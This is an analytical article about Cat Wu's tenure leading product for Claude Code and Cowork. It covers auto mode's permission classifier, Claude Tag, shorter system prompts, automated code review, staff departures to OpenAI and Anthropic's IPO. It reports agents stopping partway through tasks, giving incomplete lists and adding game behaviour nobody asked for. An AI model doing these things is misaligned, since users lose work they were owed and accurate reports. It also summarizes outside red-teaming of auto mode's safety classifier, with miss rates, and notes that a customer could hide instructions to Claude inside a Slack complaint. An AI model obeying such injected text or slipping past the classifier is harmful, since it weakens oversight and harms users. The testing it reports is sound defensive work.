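Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Some got past auto mode's check. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again with others that Anthropic had never seen. In this second group, auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging because it means Anthropic hadn't simply taught the classifier to recognise specific attacks. The attacks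 were more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so the 7 percent figure doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in daily use.

Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83 percent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI had released a new version of that mode by the time Anthropic published the results.

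The perfect score is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the newest Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. With no permission checks at all, they let through an average of 0.09 percent of the attacks, which is less than one success in 720 attempts. Anthropic described the results as a measurement of the underlying models, not of every safeguard in a finished product. The people who trained the models deserve most of the credit for their resistance to the attacks.

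### "Far lower than the average human reviewer"

Wu made her strongest public claim for auto mode in July, a few weeks before Anthropic published these figures. She told Willison that auto mode's risk from the main threats that concerned Anthropic, such as prompt injection and data theft, was "far lower than the average human reviewer". She also said the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack" that outside testers had found. When Willison replied that this was a big claim, Wu promised to publish the evidence and added that auto mode didn't catch everything.

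The tester study supports her comparison for dangerous commands in general but doesn't show whether it holds for the particular risks she named. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection but had no human reviewers to compare with auto mode, and Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,053 commands involved stealing data. Her remark about mitigating every attack was too strong if she meant that the attacks had stopped working, because Apollo still measured a 7 percent miss rate after Anthropic's improvements.

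In March Anthropic conceded that auto mode might be worse than a careful reviewer. In July and August, Wu and Anthropic compared it with an average reviewer, so both comparisons can be correct. A company choosing a default for very many users has good reason to consider the typical person, especially when so many have already turned the prompts off. A developer who reads every command before it runs on a live database has more reason to care about the March comparison, and in August Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

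Willison (2026) responded to the August announcement the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted the argument about tired users and thought auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that it had still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He also described a kind of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. He preferred that agents run without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that a successful attack would achieve little.

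That objection is hard to answer with a better classifier, because the classifier would still have to judge each action correctly. A sandbox limits the damage from any action the classifier misjudges. Users can combine the two, and Shihipar said that auto mode already reviews requests to go outside the sandbox. But sandboxes take work to set up, and people who found the permission prompts too much trouble may not bother.

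### Wu's part

Auto mode fits the goal of "zero prompts" that Wu set out in her April podcast interview. But employees had already been using auto mode for about three months, so the interview doesn't show that the idea was hers. She told Willison how widely Anthropic used auto mode and how the company had tested it, but didn't claim to have designed it.

The published credits for auto mode mainly name people other than Wu. John Hughes wrote the March account of how it works and thanked ten colleagues, not including Wu. Conner Phillippi wrote the August article with seven contributors. Its acknowledgments also list 15 other people, including Wu and Cherny. Neither article names whoever decided to make auto mode the default. A head of product would normally have a say in such a decision, so Wu probably did, but it is best credited to the team.

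Wu's last day at Anthropic was October 30, in the week scheduled for the wider rollout. Anthropic's August data covered only Claude Code, so when she left there was no comparable evidence of how well automatic approval would work in the company's other apps, where many users have never read a terminal command.

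## Summer 2026: shared agents, shorter instructions and less human code review

Auto mode made it practical to leave Claude working with nobody watching each step. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in beta to Team and Enterprise customers on June 23, 2026, depended on this. It puts an agent in a company's Slack channels, where employees give it work by typing @Claude in a message. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) called it the beginning of an evolution of Claude Code.

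Eight days later, Wu and Shihipar discussed it on stage with Willison. In that conversation, Wu gave her fullest account of how her team worked during her last months at Anthropic.

### One agent for a whole channel

A Claude Code session normally belongs to the person who starts it. With Claude Tag, everyone in a Slack channel shares the same Claude, so a colleague can read what it has done and give it the next instruction. Claude can also act without a new request, because a standing instruction applies for as long as the channel exists. It also remembers the channel's preferences, and Wu gave the example of a team that wants Claude to investigate outages but not warnings. One person tells Claude this once, in ordinary language, and it follows that preference for everyone in the channel.

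Shihipar told Willison that the memory was one text file per channel, which every session in the channel could use and add to. Administrators choose which channels, tools and data Claude can reach, and its memories stay inside those limits, so an agent set up for the sales team can't pass sales figures to engineers. Administrators can also cap spending and read a log of what Claude did and who asked for it.

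Suppose the online shop has a channel for bug reports. An engineer has told Claude to watch it, prepare a fix for every bug, and tag whoever last changed that part of the code. Wu used almost the same instruction as an example. A customer service employee then writes in the channel, without mentioning Claude, that an order with two discount codes shows a total below zero.

Claude reads the message, searches the code and finds that the checkout subtracts both discounts without checking the result. It writes a test that reproduces the negative total, changes the code and runs the tests while auto mode checks its actions. Then it opens a pull request and tags the engineer in the Slack thread. She replies that the shop shouldn't accept two codes at all. A designer asks for an error message beside the second box and a recording of the new page. Claude revises the pull request, and the engineer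 approves it. Nobody has to start a Claude Code session or copy the bug report into one.

Wu described a similar process for a new Cowork feature, in which she would ask Claude for a first version, a designer would adjust it and an engineer would finish it. Her main disappointment with Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released in June, was that it got spacing wrong and made interfaces that weren't yet a pleasure to use. The team was still working out the etiquette for steering a shared session, and people mostly learned by watching each other.

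More people can also mislead a shared agent. If the shop copies customer feedback into Slack, a customer can hide an instruction to Claude in a complaint. Shihipar cited this kind of channel as a reason companies shouldn't build their own Slack agents, and he credited auto mode with making Claude Tag workable. A company can also give Claude separate login credentials, so that it doesn't act under an employee's name and its actions are easier to trace.

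Some of the most detailed examples come from outside engineering. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a channel where Claude checks marketing material before Anthropic's lawyers see it. In one newsletter, Claude flagged three claims, then confirmed one of them from internal documents without being asked. Molly Villagra, the lawyer who had set up the channel, told Claude to try to confirm every claim it flagged in future, and Claude added that to its instructions. Each Friday, Claude proposes further changes based on the lawyers' comments, and Villagra decides whether to accept them. The time per item fell from a day or more to 30 minutes.

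Another employee asked Claude for every product problem that large customers had reported in the past week. Claude spent about 50 minutes and listed 37, of which 23 were still open. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more. If those were all separate problems, the first list had missed 29 percent of the 52.

### What the 65 percent counts

Wu told Willison that an internal version of Claude Tag "lands 65% of our product PRs". He asked whether she meant all of Anthropic, and she said the figure covered only the product engineering team. Anthropic's launch announcement gave 65 percent as the share of the product team's code rather than its pull requests.

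Those measures can differ widely. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests, 65 from Claude Tag with five changed lines each and 35 from engineers using Claude Code with 500 changed lines each. Claude Tag then accounts for 65 percent of the pull requests but less than 2 percent of the changed lines. Wu's wording is safer to rely on because she repeated it when Willison asked her to be precise.

Claude Tag seems to have got the easier work. Wu said Claude Code was still the best place for the most complex tasks, while Claude Tag suited work such as handling the bug reports that follow a new feature. She gave no figures for the size or difficulty of Claude Tag's pull requests, the time people spent correcting them, or the number that later caused faults. Claude Tag's share could also rise without replacing any existing work. If engineers kept merging 35 pull requests a week and Claude Tag added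 65 small fixes that nobody would otherwise have made, its share would still be 65 percent.

The 65 percent figure also doesn't separate AI-written code from human code. Cherny had already said in May that Claude Code wrote all of its own code, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026), so the figure mostly measures a move from one Anthropic tool to another. In the same interview, Cherny said code output per engineer had risen by about 250 percent with no decline in quality or stability. About a month earlier, Anthropic had traced weeks of complaints to three of its own changes.

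Even with those gaps, it was a large change in how the team started its work. Other companies may not see the same result, partly because Anthropic's staff do so much of their work in public channels. Wu said Claude Tag worked best when most channels were public, because it could search all of them for context. A bank that keeps its projects in private channels would get less from it.

### A system prompt 80 percent shorter

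The team had been trimming Claude Code's system prompt for months, including a 20 percent cut for Opus 4.6. In July Shihipar said it was 80 percent shorter for the most advanced models at the time, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Older models kept the full version.

He explained the cut in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), published on July 24. Early models needed blunt rules to prevent the worst mistakes, even though the rules were wrong for some requests. One rule told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. (Comments are notes for human readers, which the computer ignores.) But the online shop's CLAUDE.md file might ask for a full explanation above any function like one that calculates sales tax for 30 countries. Claude would then have to work out which of the two contradictory instructions to follow.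 It usually got this right, but it had to think harder to do so.

The new prompt tells Claude to write code that resembles the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Claude would therefore add a comment in a heavily commented file but not in one with few comments.

Examples caused a similar problem. Models from around the time of Opus 4 did better when the prompt included examples, but newer models followed them too closely. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quoted Shihipar as saying the new model was "more imaginative than the examples we give it". Willison was surprised, because giving examples was one of his main prompting tips.

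A weaker model may misjudge how many comments a file needs, so it still benefits from the crude rule. The team therefore maintains different prompts for different models. Willison pointed out that relying on judgement is harder for people who save money by sending simple tasks to cheap models. When he asked whether Fable could write more detailed instructions for Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, Wu said the team had no hard data.

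Some of the old text, including the instructions on code review and verification, moved into skills, which Claude loads only when it needs them. *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026) makes clear that the reduction applies only to the system prompt, not to all the text in a session. If a prompt shrinks from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 in a conversation of 200,000, the total falls by 4 percent.

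Anthropic reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quoted, lends this some support because it also favours shorter prompts. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of a coding agent, shorter prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut costs by 33 to 67 percent. Both companies were testing their own products, but OpenAI had no reason to help Anthropic's case.

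### The trouble with "always verify"

Wu illustrated the change with a rule about front-end work, the part of a program that users see. The old prompt told Claude always to verify such changes. That is good advice when Claude rebuilds the online shop's checkout page. The code may pass every test while a picture covers the "Pay" button, and Claude can discover this only by running the shop and looking at the page.

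Suppose a developer asks Claude to quickly change the button's text from "Pay" to "Pay now" and update the test. Under the old rule, Claude would start the whole shop, put something in the basket and go through the checkout to inspect one word. Wu estimated that some of the prompt's instructions were right 90 percent of the time, but Claude received them every time.

The team replaced the command with an explanation. In Wu's paraphrase, Claude usually can't understand what a user will experience by querying the server alone, so it should run the app after larger changes to that experience. Claude can infer from this that a one-word change rarely needs the full check.

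Wu immediately found fault with the new version too. She asked, "What is a large change?" and suggested that perhaps Claude should test small ones as well. In the shop's German version, for example, a longer button label could run off the edge of a phone screen. She advised considering how a well-meaning person might misread an instruction, then softening it until it is accurate in every case. Two days after the talk, Willison (2026) suggested the simpler approach of telling Fable to use its own judgement about when to write tests.

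Wu didn't discuss a drawback of relying on Claude's judgement. If Claude wrongly decides that a change is too small to check, it hasn't broken a fixed rule that the developer can point to, and the developer may not learn that it skipped the check until a customer complains.

### Fewer tools to choose from

The team applied the same thinking to tools. By autumn 2025 it had removed the tool that listed files but kept a dedicated search tool. By July 2026 it had removed its search tools as well, and Claude searched with ordinary Bash commands. Wu said the team tried to have few tools, each with a distinct function, so that Claude could easily tell which to use. If Claude has two ways to search for a term such as "discount", it has to choose between them every time and gains little from having both.

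A tool's design can also replace instructions. The to-do list lets Claude mark an item only as pending, in progress or completed. Shihipar wrote that those options alone suggest how to use the list, so the prompt no longer needs examples.

The team kept the separate file-editing tool because it lets the harness show users each change for approval. Wu said new users still liked the approval screen.

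The team reduced the overlap between tools and the number shown to Claude at the start of a session, but Shihipar also wrote that Claude Code now had many more tools than before. Claude doesn't see the full description of some of them until it searches for them. Neither he nor Wu thought there was an exact method for designing tools. Shihipar called it more of an art, or a biology, than a physics. His best-known addition, which lets Claude ask the user a question, was hard to evaluate because some people like being asked and others don't.

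### Automated code review

In May 2025, Cherny said that Anthropic still required a person to review code changes. A little over a year later, Wu told Willison that her team was trying to reach a point "where humans don't need to be in the loop" and had already reached it for some changes.

This took more than six months. At first, people and an automated reviewer built on Claude both checked every pull request. The team stopped requiring human review for certain files after finding that the automated reviewer caught all the problems in changes to them. It then did the same for more of what Wu called the outer layers of the product. The most critical parts still had code owners, named people who had to approve any change. These parts included the system prompt, which makes sense because a new instruction in it had made Claude worse at coding in April.

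In the online shop, the help page might be an outer layer and the payment code part of the core. Claude could change the help page with only automated review, but a change to the payment code would wait for that code's owner to review it.

When a change caused an incident, the team found the pull request responsible and updated the automated reviewer to catch that kind of fault. It also added the pull request to a set of evals, so that the team would notice if a later version of the reviewer missed the fault. Other checks included automatic tests and an environment in which Claude tried out changes by operating Claude Code.

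If an automated reviewer catches "100%" of the 30 problems that people found in a group of files, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 10 percent. That calculation also leaves out faults that both the people and the reviewer overlooked. Once people stop reviewing those files, the team can no longer compare the reviewer's findings with theirs, and it learns about misses mainly from incidents. A fault that makes the checkout slightly slower may never become an incident.

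Human reviewers also missed the mistakes in the change that leaked Claude Code's source code and the one that kept deleting Claude's reasoning in March. A useful comparison would count the faults that reached users under each arrangement, but Wu didn't give those numbers.

#### Judging their own system

Anthropic built the product, the automated reviewer and many of the evals, and it also decided when the results were good enough to do without human reviewers. It wanted to remove them because human review was slowing it down. Wu said the team started with outside evals that it trusted and added a larger internal set. The team had also hired outside testers for auto mode, but she mentioned none for code review.

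Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a change to the system prompt improved Claude's work, and Wu said it could not. The evals mainly measured whether Claude could finish a well-defined task, such as fixing a bug and passing the tests. They were weaker on habits that irritate users, such as telling them it was time to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. The team ranked these complaints and wrote evals for them one at a time, but Wu said coverage was still incomplete.

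Her answer also limits what Anthropic can conclude from its shorter prompt. "No measurable loss" applies only to the coding ability that its evals measure. The result would have been the same if removing an instruction had made Claude slightly more annoying in a way that no eval yet tested.

When an audience member asked whether Anthropic would sell tools for building evals, Wu said customers lacked skill rather than tools, since they took a long time to write good evals. A company that has automated its coding but has few evals of its own therefore can't simply copy her team's review system.

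### The forecast of proactive agents

Wu had predicted during Anthropic's May developer conference in San Francisco that agents would soon anticipate what people need. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) dates the conference to May 6. NDTV quoted her describing a future in which Claude understands what a person works on and "just sets up some of these automations for you".

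She was partly describing her own plans, since Anthropic presented proactive workflows at the same conference and Claude Tag launched seven weeks later. Her account is better judged by how much of what she described had reached customers by the time she left. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give dates for most of the relevant releases, and *Claude Code's Next Era* (Latent.Space, 2026) covers Projects, a way to run many Claude Code sessions through one conversation.

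| Date (2026) | Release | What Claude could do with less prompting | First available to |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 23 | Claude Tag | Follow standing instructions and, with an optional setting, chase unfinished tasks | Team and Enterprise |
| July 7 | Cowork on web and phones | Run scheduled tasks with the user's computer off | Max |
| August 25 | Shared memory for chat and Cowork | Use what it learned in one when working in the other | Free, Pro and Max |
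| September 16 | Chat and Cowork merged | Take on a larger task from any conversation | Pro and Max |
| September 17 | Projects in Claude Code | Split work into parallel sessions and continue after the user leaves | Selected users |
| October 21 | Claude Duet | Send a morning brief and message the user when something needs attention | US Pro and Max subscribers, by waitlist |

Most of these moved in the direction Wu described, but the user still had to start the agent. In Cowork somebody has to schedule the task, and in Claude Tag somebody usually has to write the standing instruction. The shared memory gave Claude more knowledge of a person's work, which it would require to anticipate their needs. But that memory left out Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*.

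The September merger fits a different remark of Wu's, that the versions of her product might one day merge into one text box. People no longer had to decide whether a job belonged in the chatbot or in Cowork. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, reported that Claude Code stayed separate for now and that Claude would ask before acting by default. So the merger made the agent easier to reach but no more proactive. Nolan also warned about cost, citing a Stanford study in which agents doing coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat. Ordinary questions could become much more expensive to answer if the merged product handled them the same way.

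Duet came closest to the forecast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) described an agent that watches a person's connected apps, decides what needs attention and contacts them first. It arrived five and a half months after Wu's interview and nine days before her last day. But Anthropic described Duet as doing tasks that people hand to it and checking with them before acting on their behalf, which is some way short of learning someone's routine and automating it unasked. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, wrote that Duet might misread a conversation or misjudge what was urgent, and named Karan Ahuja as the head of its team.

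Wu was therefore right about where Anthropic's products were heading, but by October only a limited group could try the product closest to what she had forecast. The company was also still working on the ability her forecast depended on most. Palazzolo reported that month in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better* that Anthropic was preparing a model with better reasoning and intuition than its existing ones.

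## October to December 2026: Wu's exit and the team she left

Wu's last working day at Anthropic was Friday, October 30, 2026. She announced her departure on X on Tuesday, November 3, and wrote the next day that she was joining OpenAI. In Asia, those posts appeared on November 4 and 5. 王 reported the first post as if her last day were still to come, but 凤凰网科技 and 信報 both place her last day in the previous week.

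In her farewell post, Wu recalled getting hooked on the early internal tool two years before, when she used it to build a training environment. She contrasted that tool with the far more independent agent she was leaving.

A commenter asked whether she would now take her six months off. According to 王, she replied "post agi!", meaning after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most kinds of work as well as people can. Four full days passed between her last day and the OpenAI announcement. She had almost certainly accepted the new job before she publicly announced she was leaving the old one, though that doesn't show which side approached the other first.

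### The job at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed the hire to Business Insider, according to 凤凰网科技. Wu leads product management for OpenAI's core products and reports to Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux. She works with Nick Turley on business products and with Ashley Alexander on consumer products.

*Claude Code 灵魂人物，开始反思 Vibe Coding 的未来了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a bigger job than OpenAI did, with Wu directly managing ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API. Those may well be the core products, but in OpenAI's description she handles the product managers' side of the work, under Sottiaux and alongside two other product leaders. That role resembles her position at Anthropic, where she also shared control with an engineering lead, but the products have far more users.

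Wu gave the number of users as one of her reasons for joining OpenAI, writing that the company had shown the world that scaling works and had brought AI to more than a billion people. 快科技's *OpenAI挖走Claude Code核心操盘手！前产品负责人Cat Wu正式加盟* (2026) reports that she also admired the company's belief that good products are central to its mission. She said she wanted to build agents that help individuals and teams while leaving them in control, so that people have more time for the work and life they love.

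New employees usually praise their employer, and none of this explains why she left Anthropic. But the remark about a billion people points to a difference between the two companies. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and its share-sale filing doesn't give its number of daily or monthly users, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. A product manager who wanted to put agents in front of the general public had good reason to prefer OpenAI.

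Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted her announcement and welcomed her. Peter Steinberger, who created the outside agent OpenClaw, also congratulated her. Anthropic had ended OpenClaw users' access to its cheaper subscription rate that spring, and Wu had publicly defended the decision.

### The other departures

Wu was the third well-known member of the Claude Code team to leave in a week. Shihipar had announced his departure on October 24. He praised Anthropic's mission, said he trusted his colleagues to lead it, and called the job his most enjoyable and at times his most stressful, according to EconoTimes' *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year* (2026). He planned to take a break and didn't say where he would go next.

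The break lasted about a month. 云头条's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) dates his OpenAI announcement to November 26, but the article appeared at 11:25 a.m. that day in China, which was still the evening of November 25 in California.

Anthony Morris, who started the desktop version of Claude Code and was one of its main developers, left on the same day as Shihipar. On November 18 a leaker who posts as Arfur Grok claimed that Morris had joined OpenAI, but Morris had announced nothing by November 27. Austin Lau, Anthropic's first growth marketer, had promoted Claude Code to developers. He announced a move to the Codex growth team on the same day Wu announced hers.

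| Person | Work at Anthropic | Left Anthropic (2026) | Move to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thariq Shihipar | Tools and how the agent interacts with users | October 24 | Announced it himself, November 25 |
| Anthony Morris | Desktop version | October 24 | Unconfirmed leak, November 18 |
| Cat Wu | Head of product, Claude Code and Cowork | October 30 | Announced it herself, November 4; OpenAI confirmed |
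| Austin Lau | Growth marketing | No date reported | Announced it himself, November 4 |

The dates in the last column are American ones.

Press counts differ because 信報 counted the people Anthropic had lost, while 爱范儿 counted those OpenAI had gained. On November 5, 信報 reported that Anthropic had lost three important people, Shihipar, Morris and Wu, in under two weeks. Three weeks later, 爱范儿 counted four, adding Lau and treating the leak about Morris as true. It concluded that OpenAI had acquired a ready-made Claude Code team.

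That is an exaggeration. One of the four was a marketer and one hadn't confirmed the move, so at most three people who had designed or built the product went to OpenAI. Claude Code also had many other contributors. The August article on auto mode alone credited or thanked more than 20 people. 爱范儿 also overstated Shihipar's part when it credited him with the skills feature, which grew out of Barry Zhang's prototype.

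### Who remained, and who took over

Cherny is the most important person missing from these lists. His departure would have raised much harder questions about Claude Code's direction. Shihipar also referred users to colleagues who would keep them informed about the product, including Lydia Hallie, who had explained the usage limits to subscribers in the spring.

There is no public sign that Anthropic has named a successor to Wu. The early reports of her move in 信報 and 快科技 mentioned no successor and included no statement from Anthropic about who would do her work. On November 27, 爱范儿 listed the vacated positions, again without naming a successor. Anthropic may have chosen someone without announcing it, or divided the job among its other product managers, of whom it had 30 or 40 in April.

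Dividing her job would be easier than it sounds because the merger of Cowork and the chat app was already changing it. The merger may also have made the job smaller or less attractive, but that is a guess, since neither she nor Anthropic has connected it with her departure.

Claude Code kept changing after she left, but releases made a few weeks after a manager leaves usually reflect decisions made while she was there. By late November, for example, auto mode had become the default on the Enterprise plan too, a change Anthropic had announced plans for in August.

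### Why the timing drew attention

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. In the United States, a company must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. Shihipar and Morris had left on October 24, and Wu left on October 30.

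The price and number of shares were still blank at that point, so investors were deciding what the company was worth just as the departures became public. An amended version soon added figures for July to September, which Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* on November 3, the day Wu announced that she had gone. Anthropic's revenue for those three months was $17.0 billion, more than in the first half of the year. But it had spent heavily on short-term computing capacity, and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

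Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $83 a share. According to 爱范儿, the price reached $115.10 that day and closed up 17 percent, at about $97. On November 24, the fourth day of trading, it closed at $81.91, slightly below the offer price. 爱范儿 blamed weaker market sentiment and an early decision by Morgan Stanley, one of the banks running the sale, to use its option to buy extra shares from Anthropic. Banks normally sell more shares than a company offers, and can support a falling price by buying the extra ones back in the market. Morgan Stanley had already got them from Anthropic, which removed that source of demand.

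The same article presents the falling share price and the departures as one run of bad luck. The dates give little reason to think the departures caused the fall. Investors who bought at $83 could already have known that Wu, Shihipar and Morris had left and Wu was at OpenAI. Shihipar's new job became public only after the price had dropped below $83. The leak about Morris came out a day or so before trading began, and the shares still rose on the first day.

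#### Guesses about money

Under Shihipar's announcement, one X user wrote that nobody who truly believed in safe AI would change companies, and that Shihipar had moved for the pay. Shihipar replied that he believed in a race to the top, in which companies push each other to improve, and that one company dominating would be good for nobody. 爱范儿 called the reply polite public relations.

The accusation and the answer are both hard to test. OpenAI may have offered a great deal of money, as companies competing for the same few people often do, but there are no published figures for Shihipar or Wu. Leaving just before a share sale can be expensive, because employees usually lose any shares they haven't yet earned through length of service, though someone who had already earned a large holding could afford to give up the rest. Without knowing what each person held and what OpenAI offered, it is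 impossible to say whether they gained or lost financially by leaving when they did.

Shihipar's answer differs from Cherny's explanation that he returned from Cursor because he missed Anthropic's safety mission. Wu's first departure took her to Cursor for two weeks, but her second took her to a company that trains its own models and competes with Anthropic in almost everything.

### What the filing says about Claude Code

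The filing for the share sale also gave new information about how much Claude Code mattered. It is a better source than an interview because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in a filing, though its descriptions are also meant to help sell shares.

Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Code "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do." Anthropic's main example was a group of NASA engineers who used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Anthropic also wrote that people had adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage, which agrees with Cherny's account that Cowork was an immediate hit. The two products Wu was in charge of therefore featured prominently in Anthropic's case to investors.

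In the third quarter of 2026, companies on the Claude Enterprise plan paid an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who didn't use Claude Code, according to 极客公园. For the top 5 percent of Claude Code users, they paid about 20 times as much, or nearly $1,500 a month each.

In a month with 20 working days, one of these heavy users would therefore spend about as much each day as a colleague without Claude Code spent all month. That daily amount is about 12 times the $6 average that Wu gave in May 2025, though her figure covered all active users, not only the heaviest.

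Suppose a company has 100 employees who use Claude Code and 100 who use only Anthropic's other products. The five heaviest Claude Code users bring in nearly $1,500 each a month, or about $7,500 in total, as much as all 100 employees who don't use it. A seller with limited computing capacity would want more customers like those five.

A summary above 极客公园's article leaves out the top 5 percent and implies that all business users of Claude Code spend 20 times as much as other people. The other 95 percent could be spending far less. If they averaged $75 a month in the example above, they would spend $7,125 in total, and the five heaviest users would account for just over half of the revenue from Claude Code users. If they averaged $300, the share of the top five would fall to about 21 percent. Without that average, nobody can calculate how much a typical Claude Code user was worth.

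The comparison is also between the heaviest users in one group and the average user in another. The top 5 percent of people who don't use Claude Code presumably spend well above $75 too. People who spend heavily on Claude Code may be programmers who would have spent more on any AI product, in which case giving it to an accountant wouldn't increase her spending 20 times.

High spending also doesn't mean high profit. A heavy user's agents consume a lot of computing power, and Anthropic had just made an operating loss because capacity was expensive. Anthropic also told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. A customer who switched would pay about $900 for work that used to cost $1,500, and would have to do two-thirds more of it to bring Anthropic the same revenue.

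#### The missing total

Anthropic's revenue table, as 极客公园 describes it, divides revenue by how customers pay, so it doesn't show how much came from Claude Code. In the first half of 2026, usage-based payments brought in $13.06 billion and subscriptions $3.22 billion. Customers can pay for Claude Code either way, so each figure includes some of its revenue.

The latest total for Claude Code is therefore still the one from February, when its run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the company. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to an annual pace of $68 billion. If Claude Code had kept its February share of about 18 percent, its revenue would have been running at roughly $12 billion a year by the time Wu left. This only illustrates the scale, since its share had been rising in early 2026 and could have risen further or fallen afterward.

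Spending by business customers also seemed to be growing quickly. By the end of September, more than 11,900 had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, compared with about 950 a year earlier. All of these figures are from before Wu, Shihipar and Morris left, so they indicate how strong the business was at that point but not how it did afterwards.

### Did the departures damage the team?

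The departures may have damaged the team. Wu ran the process that took a prototype to release, Shihipar designed tools and instructions for the model, and Morris built the version of the product that people could use without a terminal. All three left within a week, and a team can cover for one absent colleague more easily than for three, especially if the remaining staff relied on them to settle questions about each other's work.

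Much of what they knew was also unpublished, including the team's release thresholds. People who have spent a year or two learning which ideas fail can save a competitor from repeating those experiments. Codex might therefore improve faster, and Anthropic could lose ground even if its own team worked as well as before.

Claude Code's history gives two reasons to expect a smaller effect on that side. Anthropic accidentally leaked the program's source code in the spring, so competitors had already had a chance to study it. The team also replaced its own work so quickly that detailed knowledge of the October 2026 version may be of little use by mid-2027, though good judgement about which features to build or remove lasts longer.

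In an interview released around the time of his OpenAI announcement, Shihipar gave up his earlier view that an agent needed little more than Bash. He argued that models could now operate ordinary programs, such as the design tool Figma, and so could adapt to the way people work.

He had also become uneasy about letting a model make so many of the decisions. While building a video game in his spare time, he found out only by playing it that the model had added behaviour to the characters. He then created a folder called `/human` for the parts he wanted to control. Code in that folder must have plenty of comments, descriptive names and short lines, so that each file reads like a specification. The model writes the underlying engine and can test whether the game is balanced, but he decides what to change because he thinks a perfectly balanced game is boring.

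In July he had appeared beside Wu when she described her team's effort to take people out of code review. The two positions are compatible, because a team can automate routine checks and still want people to make design choices, but there is tension between them. 爱范儿 guessed that OpenAI hired Shihipar and the others for their views on what coding tools should become. If so, Anthropic lost someone who might have argued for giving users more influence over the details.

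#### The case for a product that outlasts its leaders

Wu said she had set up the release process so that engineers could make many decisions without her. If she described it accurately, it should keep working in her absence.

This argument depends on how much credit Wu deserves. If she played only a supporting role, as she modestly described it, her exit should do limited harm. Cherny thought she had been too humble, and if he is right, the loss should be greater.

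The team also still had access to better models, and a stronger Claude could hide worse product decisions for some time. So could the features that the team had planned or built before October 30.

For now, about five weeks after Wu's last day, the second reading seems somewhat more likely, mainly because Cherny stayed and the team had many other experienced people. The 2025 absence isn't a useful precedent, because two weeks was too short for the loss of both leaders to affect the product.

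A new run of bugs in 2027 would not by itself prove that the team had suffered, because the quality problems of March and April happened while Wu, Shihipar and Cherny were all there. Stronger signs would be more departures, a long gap without anyone clearly in charge of the product, or large customers moving to Codex while Anthropic's models remained competitive. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish quarterly results, but outsiders will still have trouble seeing how Claude Code is doing unless the company reports it separately.
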